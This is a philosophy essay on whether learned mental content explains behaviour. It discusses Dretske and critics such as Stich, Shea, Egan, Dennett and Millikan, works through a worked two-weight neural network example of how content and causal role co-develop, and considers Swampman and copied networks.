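The pointer reply works only if a state's content singles out one of the many things that the state indicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske used the notion of function to separate the causes that determine content from those that are merely incidental. Stich doubts that the notion can do this. He points out that during training C indicates all of the following:

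- the light is on
- the experimenter has closed the first switch
- the second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser, has closed
- pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow
- pressing the bar will produce food
- the experimenter is in the lab
- the lab has electricity
- the city's power grid is working

Stich accepts that C doesn't have the function of indicating the electricity or the power grid, but he can't see why it should have the function of indicating the light and not, say, that a press will produce food. Dretske gives no analysis of function and relies on our intuitive grasp of the word, which Stich finds too weak to settle the matter.

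The problem can also arise outside the laboratory. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, whose usually kind master, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state indicates the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness and Clyde's nasty mood. It also indicates that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. The state could represent any of these, and each would give a slightly different explanation of why Fido hides.

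Stich's butterfly example raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear what the bird's internal state indicates. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat, and birds soon learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't store the substance. A bird that lives where there are monarchs but no viceroys acquires a state that indicates monarchs. Where both butterflies are common and the bird can't tell them apart, the same kind of state indicates only that the butterfly is a monarch or a viceroy, because it often occurs when the butterfly is a viceroy.

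Suppose one species of bird lives across a state, with many viceroys at one end, gradually fewer in between, and none at the other end. Stich sees no principled way to say where the birds' internal states stop indicating "monarch or viceroy" and start indicating "monarch". When a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, it may be mistaking the viceroy for a monarch or correctly representing it as "monarch or viceroy". Stich does not know which Dretske would choose.

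Lockery and Stich extend the objection by adding monarchs that do not taste bad. The bird's state could then represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys. Dretske holds that the state represents whichever of the things it indicated explains why it causes the behaviour. Since the bird learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, Lockery and Stich infer that the state must represent only those.

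Lockery and Stich find this far too narrow, and they compare it with the case of a rat that gets food for only some of its presses in the light. By the same reasoning, the rat's state would represent only the flashes of light that went with food. They think that on any sensible theory the rat learns about the light, including the flashes that brought no food. Otherwise, they argue, we can't explain why the rat keeps pressing when no food comes. They also point out that the mechanism that triggers C doesn't distinguish one flash from another.

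But the bird can't distinguish a monarch from a viceroy either. If the state represents everything that looks the same to the bird, it represents viceroys as well as monarchs. Nothing seems to limit this expansion, so the state would represent whatever triggers it and could never be wrong.

The rat's persistence doesn't obviously show what C represents. C occurs at every flash, and its link to pressing is strong enough to survive some failures, so C's causal role alone can explain the unrewarded presses. Dretske's strict definition of indication rules out the narrowest option, that the bird's state indicated foul-tasting monarchs, because the state also occurs when the bird sees a monarch that tastes fine. The state could still be wrong if something that played no part in training set it off, like the electrode in the dark box. But if viceroys were common where the bird learned, it would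 make no mistake in avoiding a harmless one, and that is the case in which we would most like to say that the mimic has fooled it.

Human beliefs make finer distinctions still. Lockery and Stich give the example of Oedipus, who believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry but did not believe this about his mother. Because Jocasta was his mother, any state that indicated the presence of one indicated the presence of the other, so what Oedipus believed can't depend only on what his internal states indicated. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animal behaviour but is a poor model of human belief. They think a full explanation of why some birds avoid viceroys needs a state that indicates both foul-tasting monarchs and harmless viceroys, and a neural mechanism that connects the state to avoidance. They leave the question of whether representation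 adds anything to that explanation for further research.

*From natural function to indeterminate content* (1993) argues that Dretske's notion of function can't decide between "wide" content, the kind that externalists believe in, and "narrow" content, which two animals must share if they are alike inside. Several philosophers, including Dretske, had thought that his theory supported wide content. He came to aim his account mainly at the worry that externalism raises, so if function doesn't settle that content is wide, he needs another reason to think so.

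### Hofmann and Schulte on the real structuring causes

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, combine the worry about which content a state has with the worry about what caused the learned link. They argue in three steps that "meaning facts", which are facts about what an internal state has the function of indicating, are not the structuring causes of behaviour.

They first argue that Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than anyone would want to. This could happen with the rats. One rat's training depended on a lamp wired to a food dispenser, and another's might depend on one wired to a water bottle. If the meaning of each rat's state has to match whatever built the link in that rat, the two states may differ in meaning, although we would naturally say that both rats represent the light as being on.

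They then argue that even these very fine meanings didn't forge the learned link, because facts about information are better candidates. C's carrying information about the light is part of what gives C its meaning, but it is a different fact from C's having that meaning. This agrees with the timing objection, since C carried the information before training and acquired the meaning afterwards.

In their third step, Hofmann and Schulte argue that the real structuring causes are facts of "co-instantiation", that is, facts that C and the relevant condition occurred together, rather than information. Suppose that C occurred at random but, throughout training, happened to occur exactly when the light was on. C would not have indicated the light, because it could just as easily have occurred in the dark. But the rat would have got the same food for the same presses, and the same connections in its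 brain would have grown.

The lucky rat case strongly supports the view that co-occurrence, rather than indication, acts on the brain. In an ordinary rat, though, indication is still part of the explanation because, as in the answer to Kim, it is why the co-occurrences continue. This reasoning does not extend to the function of indicating the light, because C did not have that function while the early co-occurrences were building the link.

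### Shea's test for choosing a content

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers critics of his book of the same title with a way to choose among the conditions correlated with a state. He looks for one that itself helped to cause stabilisation, the process by which a behaviour is kept because of its results.

He illustrates this with a place cell, a neuron in a rat's brain that fires when the rat is in a particular place. The rat is at location L in a maze when it sees where some food is. After some internal computation it sets off in a certain direction and takes an efficient route to the food. We can suppose that it got food by setting off from L in the past, and that this reinforced both the computation and the movement. The cell was firing on those occasions, and Shea considers three conditions that its firing might represent:

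- The rat is at location L.
- The rat is at a place with a little black dot on the floor.
- The rat is at a place where certain visible features are at certain angles from one another.

All three correlate with the cell's firing. But setting off in that direction gets the rat efficiently to food because the rat is at L, and the dot on the floor doesn't help it get there. An explanation of why the behaviour was kept could mention the dot, but only if it added that a rat near the dot is likely to be at L. The same is true of the visible features. So, on Shea's test, the cell represents that the rat is at L.

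The visible features may well make the cell fire, but this doesn't make them its content, because the test isn't about what triggers the firing. Shea draws a comparison with weighing everyday objects. Bigger things tend to be heavier, so volume correlates with mass, but the scales respond to mass.

For Stich's rat, the test gives a rather different result from Dretske's description. The light doesn't cause the food to arrive, since a press would still have brought food if the bulb had blown while the second switch was closed. The closed switch is one of the causes of the food, so the test seems to favour something like "the bar is working" over "the light is on". This may sound wrong, but Shea gives almost no weight to intuitions about content in such cases.

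Shea's treatment of more complicated systems might also allow an internal state to represent the light. In one of his examples, an animal reaches for a moving object. One internal state correlates with the colours of surfaces and another with movement at particular points. The brain combines them into a state that correlates with the direction in which the whole object is moving. Only the object's direction helps to cause the successful reach, but Shea allows the earlier states to represent colours and local movements because together these make the final state a good guide to that direction. In a rat with a similar series of states, an early state might represent the light and a later one that the bar is working.

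The test handles the butterfly case well. The bird learned to avoid the butterflies because they tasted foul, so its internal state represents, roughly, that the thing in front of it tastes foul. A bird that avoids a viceroy is then mistaken, wherever it lives. The gradual change across Stich's imaginary state also matters less, because Shea doesn't require strict indication, only that the condition be more probable when the internal state occurs than otherwise. This can be true whether viceroys are common or rare, as long as enough of the butterflies taste foul. For Fido, the test picks out Clyde's violent mood rather than the sound of the lock, because the mood leads to the beatings.

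### Egan's charge that the choice depends on our interests

Egan (2020) objects in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's choice reflects what theorists find easy to understand. In his book, Shea calls a correlation's role in an explanation "mediated" if the explanation needs a further correlation, as with the black dot, and "unmediated" if it doesn't. He adds that without the further correlation it would be "opaque" how the first one helped the animal. But whether an explanation is opaque seems to depend on who is reading it.

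Egan's example is a frog that snaps at flies. A state in the frog's visual system normally occurs when a fly, a small dark moving thing or a nutritious flying object is present, since in the frog's surroundings these are nearly always the same things. Shea favours the nutritious object as the content. Egan accepts that all three correlations are objective and argues that this is the problem, because each condition causes the state and none does so more directly than the others. "Nutritious" gives the clearest explanation only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. She argues that a theory on which content is found in nature can't use our preference for clear explanations to choose between contents.

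Shea replies that causal facts determine the content and that the clarity of the explanation is a side effect. In the same way, the number of words determines how long a text is, although longer texts also tend to be harder to explain. The frog survived because it swallowed a fly. The fly's black colour didn't help the frog survive, and this is true whoever gives the explanation. Even if causal relations in biology did depend on the observer, Shea argues, content would be no worse off than the properties that other special sciences study.

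Shea's argument is stronger than Egan's, at least about the black thing. Egan compares the causes of the frog's internal state, and she is right that a small dark moving thing causes that state as directly as anything does. But Shea's test concerns what causes the frog to be fed, which we could check by experiment. If we painted the flies white and the frog still caught them, they would feed it just as well, whereas it would starve on black plastic pellets. If we removed the dot from the maze floor, a rat that set off from L in the usual direction would still reach the food. If we moved both the rat and the dot to the far corner and the cell fired there, the same direction would take the rat somewhere else. These results don't depend on which explanation we find clearer.

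Egan's argument is stronger when the remaining candidates are closer together. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether "fly" or "flying nutritious object" names the cause of the frog's survival. Stich's rat raises the same problem, because the first switch, the second switch and the fact that a press will bring food are all part of the arrangement that delivers the food. A researcher who reports one of these as *the* content may be choosing the one that suits their question. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, in describing Egan's position, compares such a gloss to a way of marketing one's research. Egan still holds this position in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, which, according to Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, uneasily combines a pragmatic view of content with realism about the vehicles that carry it.

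Even where Shea's test gives a definite answer, it doesn't show that content was present any earlier. The meals that reinforced the rat's route from L also made the place cell represent L, so the cell's representing L can't explain why the first of those meals reinforced the route. The test does offer an answer to Ludwig's question of why anyone would cite content rather than past correlations. The cell's firing correlated with the black dot as reliably as with L, so a list of past correlations would include both, but the cell's content includes only L, because only the correlation with L helped the rat reach the food.

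## How one learning process fixes both content and causal role

According to the interdependence view, Shea's place cell is the normal case, because the same history fixes both a learned state's content and its causal role. Dretske accepts that the two arise together but holds that content can still be explanatory. Which view is right depends on how the history fixes both, and there are at least three ways to understand this.

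### Three readings of the view

A key may fit a front-door lock because a factory cut both from one drawing. The drawing then explains both shapes, and neither shape explains the other, so if a worker had spoiled the lock, the key would have come out the same. Alternatively, a locksmith may have made them together, filing a little off the key, trying it, then filing a little off the lock, and repeating this until they fit. Each shape then helps explain later changes to the other. A key is called the "front-door key" partly because it opens the front door, so saying that it opens the door because it is the front-door key explains little.

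On the *common-cause reading*, training produces both a state's content and its causal role, but the content does not affect the role. If only what the state represents had been different, the state would still have done the same things.

The *reciprocal reading* fits the locksmith. At each stage of learning, what a state signals affects how its effects change, and its effects influence what it comes to signal. So content, or at least the signalling it grows out of, helps shape the state's causal role. But it would be misleading to say only that content explains role, because the influence runs both ways.

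On the *definitional reading*, having a certain role is part of what it is to have a certain content. Dretske's own account has this form, and Ludwig's timing objection relies on the fact that content can't explain whatever part of the role it already includes. Content might still explain other things, just as a burglar might take a key because it is the front-door key.

A state could fit more than one of these descriptions, but the common-cause and reciprocal readings predict different results if we interfere with learning. We could keep the training the same, change what a half-trained state signals, and see whether the state's later role changes as a result. If it does, the common-cause reading is wrong about that state. This would be very hard to do with a single state in a rat's brain, but in a small enough network it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

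### Dennett's objection to meanings as causes

A state's content usually matches its causal role. The state that represents a coming walk sends the dog to the door, and a state that represented a bath would presumably send it somewhere else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed with Dretske about how this match comes about. His chapter *Ways of Establishing Harmony* appeared in *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), a volume in which Dretske replied to each contributor. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett objects to Dretske more briefly and refers readers to the chapter and other works for closer arguments.

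Dennett thinks brains can at best approximate a response to meaning. In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he calls them syntactic engines that "mimic the competence of semantic engines". A syntactic engine responds to the physical form of its internal states, whereas a semantic engine would respond directly to what they mean. A machine that sorts letters by postcode responds only to patterns of ink, but the letters reach the right towns because engineers chose which patterns open which chutes. Dennett holds that evolution can similarly design brains that very reliably do what is appropriate, given what their states mean.

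This is why Dennett rejects what he calls Dretske's "quest for a causal role for meanings". As Dennett understands it, Dretske is looking for a system whose behaviour fits meanings because the meanings cause it to, and not by luck. Dennett says that no such system exists, human or otherwise, and compares it to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real bearings only approach. Natural selection can keep a useful variation if one turns up, but it can't ensure that one will. In his example, selection may produce snails that cope with a parasite that castrates them, or the snails may die out, and the parasite with them. He thinks human engineers are no different in kind, since a dull engineer also adopts a good design only if it happens to occur to him.

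Much of this applies to learning too, since the rat's first rewarded press was luck. But Dretske's account doesn't require a system that tracks meanings perfectly. If C's indication of the light made a difference to which connections grew, it helped to shape the rat's behaviour, even if the rat often makes mistakes. Dennett's objection is much stronger against the idea that meaning guides each movement as it happens, an idea Dretske had already given up.

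Dennett recommends the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who, like Dennett, explains the mind by natural selection, objects in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that such a prediction, taken alone, doesn't explain the behaviour. She compares it to inferring that Johnny was born on a weekday from the fact that all the boys in the room were. The inference may be correct, but it doesn't explain why he was born on a weekday.

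Millikan also asks why a little rational behaviour from an animal should lead us to expect more. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has marks that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only if we thought someone had drawn it as a map. Similarly, she argues, apparently rational behaviour supports predictions because natural selection, or something it designed, made the animal rational. That history explains the behaviour, and she compares it to Dretske's structuring cause.

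Dennett could agree with most of this. He too thinks that design makes what brain states mean match what they do, and he denies only that meaning was a further cause. His position is therefore closest to the common-cause reading, with a history of design as the cause. The fit is imperfect because he also thinks that meaning depends partly on how we interpret a system. He says there is no deep fact about which of a vending machine's coin rejections are errors, apart from the purposes of the people who use the machine.

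### Theories on which content is a role

Some philosophers think that content is itself a kind of role, so no separate process has to make the two match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes a family of theories that seek to explain an item's content by how it is used. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) describes the relevant role as the one a representation plays in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. On this view, the dog's state would represent a walk because the jingle causes it and because, together with the dog's wish to go out, it makes the dog go to the door.

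Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines conceptual role as "total causal role, abstractly described". He compares it to the culinary role of herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that matter to human dining. Similarly, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causal relations that matter to inference, decisions and the like. A symbol in the brain might mean "if", for example, because it tends to lead from "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal", and from "Felix is not an animal" to "Felix is not a cat". If one person makes these inferences faster than another, that needn't count as a difference in conceptual role.

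Block divides meaning into conceptual role, which is in the head, and an external factor that connects the representation to things in the world. He compares the belief "I am in danger of being run over" with the belief "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block has them, both are about the same man, but only the "I" belief can be relied on to make him jump aside, because he may have forgotten that he is Ned Block. Two people who each think "I am in danger" will both jump, because their beliefs have the same conceptual role. The external factor determines whom each belief is about, and so who has to be in danger for it to be true.

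The definitional reading is clearly correct for the factor in the head, because this part of content is a causal role. This factor therefore helps explain a particular jump, but it cannot explain how the belief came to make people jump. The external factor raises the problem of harmony again, because something has to ensure that the belief that makes Block jump is also about Block.

Theories of this kind also need to specify how much of a state's role belongs to its content. Block considers one person who is ready to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another who isn't. If every such difference counts, the two mean different things by "tiger", and learning almost anything about tigers will change what a person means by the word. If only some differences count, the theory needs a way to identify them, and Block doubts that separating what is true by definition from what people happen to believe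 can provide one. He suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. How much of the role we include also matters for the interdependence view, because the more we include in a state's content, the less of its role that content can explain.

Cummins (1992), in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, concludes that there is more to content than conceptual role theories can allow. He thinks they offer a plausible account of "targets", the things a system uses its representations to represent on particular occasions. Suppose a tourist in Porto takes out a map of Lisbon by mistake. How he uses the map makes Porto its target, but it is still a map of Lisbon, which is why he gets lost. If use fixed the map's content as well as its target, it would be a map of Porto, and it would be harder to explain why he gets lost. Cummins says anyone who wants to build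 a person needs a theory of representation, because good performance depends on good representation.

This objection is strongest for maps, because a map's lines resemble some street plans more than others, however people use the map. The firing of a few cells probably doesn't resemble a walk. If only learning connects a state to what it represents, Cummins's distinction doesn't settle whether the same learning also gave the state its causal role.

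### Two weights that learn together

A network with a single hidden unit shows how this could happen. The input *x* is either +1 or −1, and the target output is also *x*. The input is multiplied by an incoming weight *a* to give the unit's activity, *ax*, which is then multiplied by an outgoing weight *b* to give the output, *bax*. The incoming weight determines what the activity signals about the input, and the outgoing weight determines how the activity affects the output.

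The squared error is (*x* − *bax*)². Because *x*² is 1 for both inputs, this equals (1 − *ab*)². Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The slope of the error is −2*b*(1 − *ab*) with respect to *a*, and −2*a*(1 − *ab*) with respect to *b*. If the learning rate *r* absorbs the factor of 2, each step makes these changes:

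- change in *a* = *r* × *b* × (1 − *ab*)
- change in *b* = *r* × *a* × (1 − *ab*)

Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight multiplied by (1 − *ab*), which shrinks to zero as the network learns the task.

Suppose *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 0.2. The unit's activity is zero at first, whatever the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises *a* to 0.02 but leaves *b* unchanged, because the change in *b* is proportional to *a*. The unit now responds slightly to the input, so *b* starts to grow too, and each weight speeds up the other's growth. If *b* starts at −0.2 instead, the first step lowers *a* to −0.02, and both weights then become more negative.

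| Steps | *a* and *b* from (0, 0.2) | *a* and *b* from (0, −0.2) | Output for *x* = +1, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.2 | 0, −0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22, 0.29 | −0.22, −0.29 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.56, 0.59 | −0.56, −0.59 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.88, 0.90 | −0.88, −0.90 | 0.79 |
| End | 0.99, 1.01 | −0.99, −1.01 | 1.00 |

The two networks give the same output at every step, and both end up repeating their input, but positive activity inside them has opposite meanings and effects. After the run that started at 0.2, it signals that the input is +1 and pushes the output up, while after the run that started at −0.2, it signals that the input is −1 and pushes the output down. This difference comes from the starting sign of the outgoing weight, not from the training data, which was the same for both networks.

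The two trained networks differ in more than which values we call "positive" and "negative". If we join the incoming weight from one to the outgoing weight from the other, the product is about −1 and the hybrid gets every answer wrong, because training fitted each weight to the other weight in its own network.

### The conserved difference of squares

The final values of *a* and *b* follow from the difference *b*² − *a*², which barely changes during training. When *b* changes by a small amount, *b*² changes by about 2*b* times that amount, or 2*rab*(1 − *ab*). By the same approximation, *a*² changes by the same amount, so the difference stays close to its starting value of 0.04. Learning stops when *ab* = 1. The only pairs of weights that meet both conditions are roughly (0.99, 1.01) and (−0.99, −1.01).

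This result comes from work on linear networks, which only multiply and add. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives these equations for the strength of a single input-output pattern in a network with one hidden layer. Doubling *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the output or the error. Saxe and colleagues use Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, to show that *a*² − *b*² therefore stays constant. On a graph of *a* against *b*, learning follows a hyperbola until it reaches the curve where *ab* equals the pattern's strength, here 1.

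The hyperbola for our two runs has two branches, one with *b* positive and one with *b* negative. Since *b*² always exceeds *a*² by 0.04, *b* can never be zero, so neither run can cross to the other branch. With real training steps, the difference is only approximately constant. At a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.033, a change too small to alter the final weights to two decimal places.

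Similar quantities exist in somewhat more complex systems. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version for linear networks whose layers learn at different rates, with the squares weighted by those rates. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) finds a conserved difference of squares in a simplified form of the networks used in language models.

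### Interfering with the unit

The small network also allows the test that would be hard in a rat. Suppose we stop the run from (0, 0.2) after ten steps, when the weights are 0.22 and 0.29, and reverse the sign of *a*. The unit's activity now signals the opposite of what it did before, although we haven't changed the data or the outgoing weight. When training resumes, the outgoing weight shrinks from 0.29 to about 0.18 over the next ten steps, while the incoming weight climbs back to zero. Both then grow, and the network ends near (0.99, 1.01) as before. If we reverse the sign of *b* instead, it stays negative, the incoming weight becomes negative too, and the network ends near (−0.99, −1.01).

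So what the unit signals affects what it later does, and vice versa. This rules out the pure common-cause reading for this network and supports the reciprocal one. The influence isn't equal, though. The outgoing weight was larger, so it determined the sign of both in the long run.

This is nearly the reverse of Dretske's picture, in which learning recruits a state that already indicates something. In the run from (0, 0.2), the unit signals nothing at first, but it already has an outgoing connection, so activating it with an electrode would change the output. Training then makes the unit's activity signal whatever suits that connection. Even indication therefore comes too late to explain which way the unit affects the output, an explanation that the timing objection had still allowed Dretske.

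But the same equations also produce Dretske's order of events. If *a* starts at 0.2 and *b* at 0, the unit responds to the input from the beginning but has no effect on the output. Training gives it one, and the weights end near (1.01, 0.99). If *a* starts at −0.2 instead, they end near (−1.01, −0.99), so here what the unit signalled at the start determines its eventual effect on the output. In general, the weight with the larger initial magnitude determines the final sign of both. If the weights start exactly equal and opposite, such as 0.1 and −0.1, training shrinks both towards zero and the network learns nothing. Saxe and colleagues show that the point where both weights are zero is unstable, so the slightest disturbance would restart learning.

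Dretske's order is therefore one of several possibilities. His earlier description of beliefs fits a more gradual process. In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, Dretske (1983) characterises beliefs in terms of structures that have "through learning, acquired a certain information-carrying role", which seems to allow learning to create the indicator as well as put it to use.

A single multiplying unit may not represent anything. *Strong liberal representationalism* (Artiga, 2022) argues that many simple detectors, which respond to a specific stimulus and trigger a particular effect, are genuine representations, partly because treating them as such helps to explain behaviour. On a stricter view, the example involves indication and causal role, but content would need something more. On either view, the reciprocal reading supports less than a defender of content might want, because the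 half-trained unit influences its own future role through what it signals but may not yet have any content that could be false.

### What two weights can't show about large networks

The example has one unit and one fact to learn. For larger networks, Saxe and colleagues get equations this simple only by assuming uncorrelated inputs and choosing starting weights so that different patterns don't compete for the hidden units. With random starting weights the patterns do compete, but the equations still described learning reasonably well when those weights were small. A simulated nonlinear network learned in a similar way on the one task they tried, but they warn that this resemblance is "likely to be problem dependent". According to *Neural networks* (2023), exact solutions are possible for linear networks trained on squared error, while the corresponding problem for nonlinear networks is challenging.

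Some details of the example depend on the kind of unit and the training method. If the unit uses the tanh function, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, reversing the signs of both weights still leaves the output unchanged. But many networks use units that give zero for any negative input. Such a unit would respond only to *x* = +1 if *a* were positive and only to *x* = −1 if *a* were negative, so reversing both signs would change the behaviour. Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that steadily shrinks every weight, would also shrink the difference of squares, making it harder and harder to tell from the final sizes of the weights which one was larger at the start.

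With many hidden units, more than the sign can vary. In a linear network, we can rotate the hidden activity without changing the output, provided we rotate the outgoing weights to match. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights could therefore carry the same information along quite different directions, each with outgoing weights suited to it. So two networks can behave alike without sharing a direction that has the same content and the same role in both.

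Large networks also have many layers, which may learn at different rates. An early layer might come to signal something because one downstream part of the network uses that signal, and a second part might start using it much later in training. The early layer and the first part would have shaped each other, roughly as *a* and *b* do. The second part would have recruited a signal that already existed, as happened with C in Dretske's rat. We can't work out from the two-weight example how often either happens.

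## Duplicates and copies that never learned

The network whose weights ended near 0.99 and 1.01 learned to repeat its input. Another network could have the same weights without having learned anything, because someone copied them or because a random draw happened to produce them. If training gave the first network's hidden unit a content, and content depends on history, then the same unit in a randomly set network has none. Yet the two networks give the same outputs, so content seems to make no difference to what a network does.

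Davidson described a human version of this case in 1987. In his story, quoted in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014), lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met anyone, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. Millikan reached a similar conclusion in 1984, but she stressed the replica's lack of an evolutionary history rather than, as Davidson did, its lack of dealings with the world.

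Ludwig's simpler case against Dretske is a person who has existed for only five minutes but whose acts we would still explain by reasons. For those who think five minutes is too short for anyone to have thoughts, he extends the person's existence to thirty years, as long as the person's dispositions did not come from recruitment. The thirty-year version is the better objection, because someone could agree that thoughts require a history of contact with the world and still doubt that they require the particular history Dretske describes.

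### What the present state screens off

Let *W* stand for a network's present weights, *x* for its input, *y* for its output and *H* for its learning history. Then:

P(*y* | *W*, *x*, *H*) = P(*y* | *W*, *x*)

Once we know a network's weights *W* and input *x*, learning about its history doesn't change the probability of any output, because the network computes its output from *W* and *x* alone. This also holds for a network that chooses its output partly at random, provided that the random choice doesn't depend on the history except through *W* and *x*. If the system carries anything else over from its past, such as a stored record of earlier inputs, we have to include that in *W* or *x*. For an animal, *W* would have to cover the whole present state of its body.

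The same is true of content if the weights and the history together determine it. Every history that could have led to *W* gives the same probability for *y*, so knowing that the actual history was one that confers a certain content doesn't help predict *y*. If *C* is the content, P(*y* | *W*, *x*, *C*) = P(*y* | *W*, *x*).

A system's history can still help us predict its behaviour. Suppose a drawer contains fifty networks that learned to repeat their input and fifty that learned to reverse it. We take one out and give it an input of +1. The chance that it will output about +1 is one half if we know nothing else, but we can be almost certain of that output if we know the network learned to repeat. The history helps because we can infer from it what the weights are probably like, and it stops helping once we have read them.

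A present state screens off any earlier cause that works through it in this way. If we know that the second-last domino in a row is falling against the last, we don't need to know who pushed the first to predict that the last will fall, but that push still helped cause the fall. So the equation shows only that history doesn't help predict an output once we know the weights and the input. History can still explain why the weights have those values. Similarly, on Shea's account, past stabilisation explains why a system has a mechanism suited to certain results, and the mechanism explains how the system produces them.

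This argument better supports the claim that history is a cause than the claim that content is. The push helped cause the state of the second-last domino, but it is much less clear that content helped cause *W*. If a state acquires its content only as training shapes the weights, the timing objection still applies.

### Copies and chance duplicates

If we draw the small network's two weights uniformly at random between −2 and 2, about one pair in thirty will have a product within 0.1 of 1. A network with such a pair nearly repeats its input. A large model would almost never get useful weights this way, but they are easy to copy from a model that has already learned.

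The equation starts from the weights, so it doesn't distinguish a copy from a lucky draw. But if the original network had learned to reverse its input, the copy would reverse its input too, while the lucky draw would be unchanged. What the original learned therefore explains the copy's weights, even though the copy never learned anything itself. Similarly, the times in a reprinted railway timetable are right because someone once checked them, even if the printer has never seen a train, whereas ink spilled in the same pattern would be right only by luck.

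Copying is important in Millikan's account of kinds. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, partly because frogs' genes are copies of earlier genes. She describes a man tomorrow as a sort of copy of himself today. Swampman resembles Davidson closely enough for us to learn about either from the other, but no copying process links Swampman to human beings in general, so Millikan concludes that human psychology doesn't cover him. Shea objects that this doesn't explain why facts about content should depend on ancestry. Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, because falling depends on present physical properties, and one might think that content does too.

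For networks, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with natural selection and proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error during training. The comparison is imperfect because mutations are random, while training changes weights in a direction that reduces error. If the function belongs to the configuration, a copy plausibly inherits it and a duplicate that arose by chance does not. This matters in practice because a language model's users normally use copies of the trained weights.

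Dretske seems committed to denying that content explains what a copied network does. He denied that a moth's inherited wiring gives content the explanatory role that a rat's own learning gives it, and a copied network, like the moth, hasn't learned anything relevant in its own lifetime. But it seems arbitrary to give content an explanatory role in the original network and none in the copy, because what the original's states indicated during training is still part of the reason why the copy's states have their effects.

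### Accepting that Swampman has no content

Davidson and Millikan accept that Swampman has no thoughts, at least at first. Millikan adds that his organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to someone's interests. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) illustrates the point with a man who is having a heart attack when his exact duplicate appears. The man's heart is malfunctioning because it is supposed to pump blood, which is what natural selection favoured hearts for doing. On this view, the duplicate's heart cannot malfunction, because it has no such history and so there is nothing it is supposed to do. Similarly, no state of the duplicate's brain could be mistaken.

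Many people find this incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes these theories as making content depend at least partly on functions. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that in an informal survey of its author's colleagues, all sympathetic to explaining the mind in natural terms, Swampman was the most important reason for rejecting such theories.

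Defenders often reply that the intuition is weak evidence. Lalor reports that they regard their theories as empirical accounts of what content is, not as analyses of how we ordinarily think about it. Lalor also suggests that the intuition is so strong because we rightly assume that anything that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, an assumption that works only because convincing accidental ducks almost never occur. Shea describes a related reply from the philosopher David Papineau, who holds that our explanations of behaviour rely on historical properties but would rely on something else if swamp creatures were common.

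Ludwig anticipates the complaint that his five-minute person begs the question. He answers that we can easily imagine explaining this person's acts by reasons, which is at least some evidence that thought doesn't require Dretske's kind of history. It is some evidence, but it mainly shows that we don't check people's histories before we explain what they do. Even if thought does require such a history, we could explain acts by reasons without knowing that, just as people identified gold for centuries without knowing what made it gold.

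Shea's own argument relies less on intuition. Imagine a machine, Catcher, that came together by chance and reliably catches moving objects, adjusting its reach if they change course. Another chance-built machine, Misser, just as reliably reaches slightly too far to the side, so that each object glances off its hand. Now suppose an accident makes Catcher behave like Misser. We could say it has started to fail at catching, or that it now succeeds at deflecting objects. Shea argues that nothing about a machine without a history settles which description is right. Since he thinks content explains success and failure, he concludes that content has nothing to explain here.

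One might say that catching counts as success if it will benefit the machine in future. Shea replies that a great many effects would be beneficial in some circumstances, and that we need history to say which circumstances count. He also limits his conclusion to fairly simple systems. A swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the first moment, so accepting his argument about Catcher doesn't require us to deny that Swampman thinks.

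### How soon content could begin

Davidson allowed that a being created by accident could come to think once it had acquired the right causal history. In another of Shea's examples, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a machine that moves along a bench and stops at a certain place. At first, stopping there is neither a success nor a failure. But if the machine recharges at a power source there, its past visits help to explain why it is still running and still goes there. If a fault later makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed. Shea says that systems built by chance would also soon acquire states with content if they learned from feedback.

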